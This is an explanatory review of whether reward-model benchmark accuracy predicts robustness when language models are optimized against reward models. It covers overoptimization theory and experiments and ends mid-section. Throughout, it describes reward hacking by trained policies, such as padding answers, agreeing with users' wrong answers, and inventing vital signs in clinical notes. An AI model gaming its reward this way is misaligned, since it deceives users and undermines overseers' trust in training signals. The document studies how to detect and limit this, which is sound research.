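# Whether reward model benchmark accuracy predicts robustness under policy optimization

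## What benchmarks measure and what optimization does to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

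Before training a policy, a team has to choose a reward model. It could train one policy against each candidate and compare the results, but each candidate would add the cost of another run. Leaderboards are a less expensive guide. They rank reward models by benchmark accuracy, the share of items in a fixed test set on which the reward model agrees with a reference label. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) says that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use and so save the cost of full experiments. Benchmark accuracy may not predict this well, because training generates responses that are not in the test set and favours those the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

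### How reward models and judges produce scores

A scalar reward model outputs a single number. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by adding a layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. They then fit it to preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two responses as the better. The standard fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores into a probability that response A beats response B:

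P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over the pairs. This loss is large when the rejected response outscores the chosen one and close to zero when the chosen one is well ahead. It does not directly constrain the scores of responses unlike those in the training pairs.

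A judge is a language model prompted to grade responses. It may rate one response at a time or pick the best of several. It may use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion as met or not met. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and third criteria earns 4 points out of 6. A judge that checks a response against a reference answer or a rubric is called a verifier.

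A judge's benchmark score depends on whether it compares responses or rates them one at a time. The judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two responses in both orders and accepts a preference only when the two verdicts agree, which guards against a bias towards whichever response comes first. On RewardBench 2, this judge scored 90.7% when it compared responses and 86.1% when it rated them individually. Malik and colleagues test judges in both modes, comparison and individual rating, and report the better result for each. A team whose training run needs a separate rating for every response may therefore use a judge in its weaker mode.

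### What the benchmarks count

The simplest test item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gets 50% right. Most RewardBench 2 items have one correct response and three wrong ones, and the correct one must outscore all three, so guessing gets 25% right. This stricter rule alone lowers scores. A reward model that gets 90% of single comparisons right would get about 73% of these items right if the three comparisons were independent. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-response item into three pairs, so its RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

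Six benchmarks recur in the literature:

- *RewardBench* has pairs from chat, reasoning and safety, with subtle but checkable faults in the worse answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact.
- RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, by the count in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and presents right and wrong answers in three styles each. Its "hard" score covers the cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.
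- RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, both on pairs and on larger sets with one preferred response.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines human votes between responses with problems whose answers a program can check.
- RewardBench 2 covers six domains, mostly with new prompts from real users.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same model, as *FastGuide* (2026) describes it, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

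Scores on the newer benchmarks have risen quickly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter scalar model on tens of millions of preference pairs, and the model outscored every earlier open reward model. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary language model as the judge and gave it a library of criteria and checking tools.

| Reward model or judge | Source and date | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
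|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (scalar) | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-235B with adaptive rubrics | *Open Rubric System*, February 2026, later revised | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as judge | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

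Small differences in such a table mean little. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 64.7 on RM-Bench in Liu and colleagues' paper and 72.1 in *Open Rubric System*, and that 7.4-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

Even before any training starts, which of two reward models is more accurate can also depend on the benchmark. The main 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model beats plain Qwen3.5-27B on RewardBench 2, by 84.1 to 81.1. But on IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a reward model ranks responses by how closely they follow instructions, Chen and colleagues list an average rank correlation of 0.133 for the Skywork model and 0.411 for Qwen. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a similar reversal between newer judges. Kimi-K3 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 80.9% to 63.0% on a PPE set but trails it by 60.5% to 69.0% on Nectar, another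 collection of preference data. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models improved from about 80% to above 90% on the original RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same.

### How optimization uses the scores

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses follow a new distribution, in which high-scoring responses are more likely than they were under the original policy.

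KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N it has a closed form:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction q of the policy's own responses. Best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × q^(N−1), since any of the N samples could be that response and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) log q. For the winning response, log q averages −1/N, so the KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, assuming no ties. This is about 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

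PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the weights themselves, in a loop:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response. Many set-ups subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy.
3. A second network predicts what the policy would score on average. The difference between the actual score and this prediction is the advantage.
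4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.
5. The updated policy writes the next batch.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives one response out of eight a score of 1 and the others 0, the accepted response has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. These advantages are the same whether the accepted response is right or wrong, so the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct, directly affects what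 the policy learns. If all eight responses receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy.

Both algorithms use on-policy responses, which are drawn from the policy being trained and change as training proceeds. A benchmark's responses are fixed, and most come from other models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a generalization problem, in which the reward model goes from interpolating to extrapolating as the policy moves far from the reward model's training data.

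### The rise and fall of the gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens under optimization pressure. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score was the gold reward, the more trusted measure used to check the result. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked both rewards.

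The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward stalls or falls. Much of it comes from reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward through the reward model's errors, without giving better answers.

Simple curves fitted the gold reward R well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they are:

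best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α governs the early gain, and β governs how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/2β, so halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized against further before the gold reward fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance and acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

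The same experiments provide early evidence on whether a static test predicts robustness. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of the model size and amount of data used to reach that loss. They found "some weak evidence" for this. The result is mildly encouraging for benchmarks, but the conditions were favorable because the held-out pairs had the same source and labeller as the training pairs, which a public leaderboard can't guarantee.

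Falling returns also appear with later reward models when answers are checked for correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in best-of-N selection on PPE's checkable problems, the accuracy of some reward models' picks flattened or dropped as N grew.

### Three outcomes under one name

Studies that compare benchmark accuracy with "downstream performance" may mean any of three things by it.

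Most often they mean the best score the trained policy reaches, either in gold reward or on tests such as mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues, for instance, report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run. This is the right measure for a team that can measure true quality during training and stop in time, but it leaves out any later decline.

Other studies look at the gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how far the training curve overstates the real improvement. This gap matters most to teams without a trusted measure, since they see only the proxy. Comparing gaps fairly requires a common scale. Doubling every score from a scalar reward model doubles the apparent gain without changing the model's accuracy, so Gao and colleagues recentred and rescaled their reward models before comparing them.

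A third group of studies tests whether a specific exploit appears. Gao and colleagues mention that in their other experiments, policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. An exploit like this can develop while the average gold reward is still rising, and a gold reward model that also favors long answers would not detect it.

These three outcomes don't always change together, even when the reward model stays the same. In Gao and colleagues' runs, PPO at first showed a larger gap than best-of-N at equal proxy reward, but later reached a higher gold peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, although the gap was almost the same for both. Because the reward model was the same in each comparison, its benchmark accuracy could not have predicted these differences. When the reward models differ, a benchmark can also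 predict one outcome and miss another. A test set with few long, wrong answers might correctly identify the reward model that produces the best policy at its peak, but fail to show that the policy will later pad its answers.

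## What theory says accuracy can guarantee

Accuracy is the share of comparisons a reward model ranks correctly, regardless of which responses it misjudges or by how much. If the errors are simple random noise, accuracy is enough to calculate how much of a policy's gain in proxy reward is real. Otherwise, two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies.

### Independent Gaussian noise

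In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) relate accuracy to overoptimization using a model in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. They solve the model numerically, but it also has a closed-form solution.

Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold rewards across the policy's responses, and draw two responses at random. The difference between their gold rewards and the difference between their proxy rewards are again normal, with the same correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. Geometrically, the two differences behave like the projections of one random point in the plane onto two axes that meet at an angle of arccos ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the signs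 disagree for a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of directions. Therefore:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A response with a high proxy score is usually better than average, but noise has usually raised its score too. If the variables are normal and the proxy and gold rewards have correlation ρ, a response that scores c above the mean on the proxy has an expected gold reward ρ²c above the mean. So if optimization selects responses by proxy score alone, a fraction ρ² of the gain in proxy score is real. Accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 correspond to correlations of 0.59, 0.81 and 0.95, which means that about 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90 of the gain is real.

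The real share measures the gap between proxy and gold reward rather than the quality of the resulting policy. Under best-of-N, a reward model in this setting achieves a fraction ρ of the gold gain that a perfect reward model would. At 70% accuracy, only 35% of the apparent gain is real, but the policy still gets 59% of the gold gain it would get with a perfect reward model.

Higher accuracy improves both outcomes in this model, but the model is incomplete. In it, the gold reward rises in fixed proportion to the proxy and never falls, whereas Gao and colleagues observed a fall. Some of Wen and colleagues' own best-of-N results also lie well off the predicted curve.

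The formula also applies only to random pairs of the policy's own responses. Benchmark designers choose their pairs deliberately, so a leaderboard score can't simply be plugged into the formula. With the same noise, the reward model with 80% accuracy on random pairs would have 97% accuracy on pairs whose gold rewards are two standard deviations apart, and 69% on pairs half a standard deviation apart.

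### A rare exploit

Suppose 0.1% of the policy's responses share a pattern, such as a confident claim to have checked the answer, and the reward model scores these responses above all others even though they are bad. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A test with 2,000 pairs could not detect this drop, because its standard error at 90% accuracy is about 0.7 points.

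Optimization is much more likely to reveal the flaw. Best-of-N returns the pattern whenever at least one of the N samples contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 1,000. In GRPO training with 256 responses per step, 23% of steps initially include at least one such response. That response has the highest score in its group, so the update makes the pattern more likely to appear in later steps. How soon this happens depends on the pattern's exposure, which is the policy's probability of producing it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it.

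A KL penalty limits the growth but may not keep the pattern rare. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a pattern starts at 0.1% of responses and outscores everything else by 7λ, its odds are multiplied by about 1,100 and its share rises to 52%.

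*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formal version of this problem. In its example, a policy has one good output and many bad ones, and the bad ones have a small total probability ε. The judge overrates every bad output by the same amount, so its mean squared error on the policy's responses is proportional to ε and can be arbitrarily small. Yet for any ε above zero, strong enough optimization makes the policy produce almost only bad outputs.

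Small average error does not by itself keep regret small. Regret is how far a policy falls short of one trained on the gold reward, when both are measured by gold reward minus the KL penalty. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, a small enough ε does keep bad outputs rare if the strength of optimization is fixed in advance. That guarantee can fail if a team validates the reward model first and then optimizes against it with no limit on strength.

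Dandapanthula and colleagues also show the effect in a language model. Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after a user says they believe a wrong answer, and it can give only the correct answer or the user's. The judge rewards agreement with the user. The untrained policy is wrong 3.1% of the time, while the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, which the researchers calculate exactly from the answer probabilities, is wrong 37.7% of the time. They built the flaw into the judge, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. A test set that paired correct answers with the user's wrong ones would have exposed the flaw, but random samples from the untrained policy rarely include a wrong answer.

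Strong optimization depends on how a reward model ranks the responses it scores highest. Best-of-1,000 sampling typically picks from about the top 0.1% by proxy score. Only one random pair in a million has both responses in that range, so accuracy on random pairs gives almost no information about the ranking there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes, on theoretical grounds, that reward errors in the high-reward region are the ones that matter for training.

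### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit above does damage because it is systematic, but errors can also do damage because they are large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed reward distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a score x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any limit above zero on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. They take all responses that score above a threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant, so that these responses contribute at least c to the average. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose,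 and with a heavy tail this product goes to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. With t = 10,000 and c = 10, the policy produces extreme responses 0.1% of the time instead of once in a trillion. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the tail shrinks exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

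A companion theorem shows that if the gold reward has a light tail, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. The policy in the example can therefore have a very high proxy reward and almost the same gold reward as before training. Neither theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality. But the theorems don't show that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think a KL-penalized run is more likely to move far from the starting policy.

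Accuracy cannot show whether a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, because it depends only on their order. For example, if the scores are normally distributed, replacing each one with its exponential preserves every ranking, and therefore accuracy, but produces a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Best-of-N would pick the same responses with either set of scores, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could behave quite differently.

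Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only responses whose proxy score exceeds a steadily rising threshold. Here they do assume that error and gold reward are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, the accepted responses end up no better on average than unfiltered ones, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as it does for Gaussian noise, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward of the accepted responses grows without bound.

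Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selection can keep raising gold reward if the errors depend on gold reward. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others have no error, so the reward model is right on average at every level of gold reward. As the selection threshold rises, however, nearly all accepted responses come from the group with errors, because large errors are much more common than very high gold rewards. The paper says the average gold reward of accepted responses approaches 0. The correct limit is 1, but the argument still holds because even extreme selection can't raise the average above 1.

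To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward and add 13 nats of KL divergence, which is very little reward for that much divergence. They could not rule out that a stronger search would find worse cases.

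If these reward models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on response quality, with some features raising the proxy score while making responses worse. The rare exploit is an error of this kind, and it is a more relevant threat than heavy tails for judges with a fixed scale. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but a judge can still give a bad answer a 1.

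### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model with no ranking errors can be a poor choice for training. A policy-gradient algorithm learns from differences between the scores of responses that the policy produces. When those differences are tiny, it learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

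Reward variance measures these differences. It is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. For example, a policy might choose between a good response and a bad one, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.01 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty takes 100 times as long with the second to reach any given probability of the good response.

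Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound on optimization time for language models, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average initial reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small, and that the higher derivatives are also small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly after a slow start.

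Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response. They show that:

- For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses. The inaccurate one gives a much higher score to one good response and ranks the rest wrongly.
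- The best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose two reward models each single out a different good response. A policy that almost never produces one of those responses gets nearly constant scores from the corresponding reward model, but may learn quickly from the other.

Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

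They tested the theory on a Pythia-2.8B policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, providing the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a further one by compressing the gold reward's score differences while keeping its rankings. After putting all scores on a common scale, they measured the following:

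| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
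| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was then trained for six epochs with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other samples from the same prompt. Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

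Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. These negative correlations are partly due to the design of the comparison, which includes a reward model built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

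In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest proxy gains, but not higher gold rewards.

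These results concern how fast a policy learns, not reward hacking. High reward variance moves a policy quickly towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. When policies were trained for longer on the learned proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the policy's own responses tended to cause hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy therefore still matters for hacking, especially when it is measured on the policy's own responses.

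The choice of algorithm also matters, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform compression of the scores. This division can't restore information lost to noise, however, and Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends.

### Guarantees from correlation and coverage

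Theory does offer protection against hacking when one knows more than accuracy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between proxy and gold rewards under the starting policy. They make no assumption that errors are normal or independent. Let P and G be the changes in average proxy and gold reward after optimization, each in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy. Then:

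G ≥ (P − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's responses, minus one. The bound requires that the new policy never produce a response that was impossible under the old one.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, optimization raises the proxy mainly through the remainder. But the remainder's variance is only 1 − ρ², so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any further proxy gain must come from the gold reward.

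Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all gold rewards with the given correlation:

G ≥ ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

This is slightly stronger and reaches zero at the same point. For best-of-N, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), so one can compare the guarantee with the prediction under Gaussian noise. The table below assumes normally distributed proxy scores and uses the arcsine formula to convert accuracy to correlation. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

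| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation | Best-of-16 gain with Gaussian noise | Best-of-16 gain guaranteed by correlation | Largest N with a positive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.04 | none | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.43 | 0.23 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.05 | about 150 |

High correlation therefore protects against mild optimization, but this protection disappears as optimization gets stronger. Even with a correlation of 0.95, a group that makes up 0.1% of responses can be nearly 10 standard deviations worse than predicted from their proxy scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that correlation places no constraint on responses the starting policy never produces. Leaderboards also don't usually report the correlation that the guarantee needs, and it can be calculated from accuracy only under extra assumptions such as normality.

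Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in gold reward below the starting policy's level. A positive bound rules this out, but a policy with a positive bound may not exist. They recommend penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, because it increases more when rare responses become common. Raising a pattern from 0.1% to 50% of responses produces a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 249.

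In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model provided the gold reward and a smaller one the proxy. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best penalty weight of each type raised it to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Most of the benefit came from using a penalty, not from the type of penalty. Choosing the weight this way requires access to the gold reward.

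Another kind of guarantee depends on where a team measures the error. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, for KL-penalized training that reaches its exact optimum:

regret ≤ (coverage factor × error variance) / 2λ

The error variance is the variance of the difference between proxy and gold rewards on the responses the team checks. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policies that training might produce and its probability in the checked sample. Each of these policies is optimal for some reward on the straight line between the proxy and the gold reward. In the rare-exploit example, a sample from the starting policy has a tiny error variance, but the coverage factor can approach 1,000 and cancel the benefit of that small variance.

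Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore use envelope sampling, which collects gold labels from a distribution that gives more weight to responses the optimized policy might favour. This minimizes the worst-case coverage factor if the gold reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge. They say this assumption usually can't be verified. In the trivia experiment, the error rate after optimization was still above 33% when the judge was corrected with 256 labels from the starting policy, but 2.1% when it was corrected with 256 envelope labels.

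They found a similar difference when they trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the reference in place of physicians. The original judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of Qwen3-4B's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight labelled notes came from the starting policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

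## Controlled experiments with a stand-in for human judgment

Theory does not establish which kinds of error reward models make, or how often two equally accurate models produce policies of unequal quality. Answering these questions requires many optimization runs and a trusted way to evaluate each one. Controlled studies usually follow Gao and colleagues in using a second reward model for this evaluation, in place of human judgment.

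### What a gold reward model buys and costs

In the most detailed test of accuracy in this setting, Wen and colleagues applied best-of-N with 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts. Doing this for ten reward models took about 35 million scores, which a gold reward model can supply but a panel of people could not. The gold model also gives the same answer every time, so any disagreement with the proxy counts as the proxy's error. Researchers can make the proxy as bad as they like by giving it fewer or worse labels.

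Because a gold reward model stands in for human raters, the experiment measures only how far two models agree. Gao and colleagues point out two ways this can mislead. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, but the gold model can't reproduce this mistake because its scores are treated as the truth. The proxy and gold models may also share errors, and exploiting those errors would then be counted as an improvement.

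Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found clear signs of shared errors. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On the task of judging how helpful a chat response is, mean accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 69.2% across the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.7 points or less. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time.

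Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one selecting responses scored its selections higher than other reward models did. A gold model built on the same base as the proxy will therefore tend to understate the damage from optimization. Ensembles of reward models also failed to prevent some exploits, because every member made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 model as their main gold measure, but it was trained on the same data as the proxies, so they also used an unrelated model, PaLM 2, to compare responses.

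### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues built their ten reward models from one base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one training set of about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public sources. The only planned difference was the share of pairs in which they swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random. The swaps overlapped, so a training set with 10% of its pairs swapped differed from one with 15% swapped in only 5% of pairs.

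Each reward model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 gold-proxy pairs. Wen and colleagues needed to optimize only ten policies with each algorithm, because they could score each policy with all nine reward models it wasn't optimized against. The 90 results are therefore far from independent. All policies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the algorithms were PPO with no KL penalty and best-of-1,280, which is about 6.2 nats from the starting policy. The prompts and the response pairs for measuring accuracy came from RewardBench. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model.

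The outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold reward of the proxy-trained policy − gold reward of the starting policy) / (gold reward of the gold-trained policy − gold reward of the starting policy)

Both trained policies use the same settings. If the starting policy has a gold reward of 0, and training raises it to 4 with the gold model and to 3 with the proxy, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse. The ratio can exceed 1 for PPO but not for best-of-N, because no selection rule beats choosing by gold reward.

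Wen and colleagues first define "regret" as the shortfall from the best policy within the same KL divergence, so a higher value is worse. Because that best policy is unknown, they substitute the normalised drop ratio and still call it regret, although a higher ratio is better. The positive correlation they report between accuracy and regret therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

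### Accuracy predicts best-of-N better than PPO

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues call the result a "weak positive correlation", which understates it, since a benchmark with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75 would be a useful first filter.

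Accuracy would be less reliable for choosing the proxy that produces the best policy. Wen and colleagues also took the policy trained on the most accurate proxy, ranked it among the policies by gold reward, and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and about 0.31 if the choice among nine proxies were random. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

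Best-of-N is easier to predict because it only selects among responses that the starting policy writes. All ten reward models choose from the same kind of responses, and an error on one response doesn't affect which responses the policy writes next. Under PPO, two reward models that agree on nearly all of the starting policy's responses can train it toward different responses early on, and after that they score different text. Gao and colleagues reported that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, but only with the logarithm of N under best-of-N.

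PPO runs are also noisy, and ten policies is a small sample. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeat the PPO analysis with the same reward models and several KL penalties. At zero penalty, the setting of the main experiment, the Spearman correlation is 0.484 instead of 0.610. They give no reason for the change, which is nearly as large as the gap between PPO and best-of-N. With a penalty of 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.669, perhaps because the policy stays closer to its starting point. But the average reciprocal rank falls from 0.52 to 0.40, so accuracy gives a better overall ranking but is worse at identifying the top performer. Because the zero-penalty correlation differs so much between the two analyses, neither change is firm evidence about the effect of KL penalties.

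### What changes the correlation

Wen and colleagues next kept the policies fixed and varied the test set. For most of these comparisons they drew 64 versions of each test set and averaged the results.

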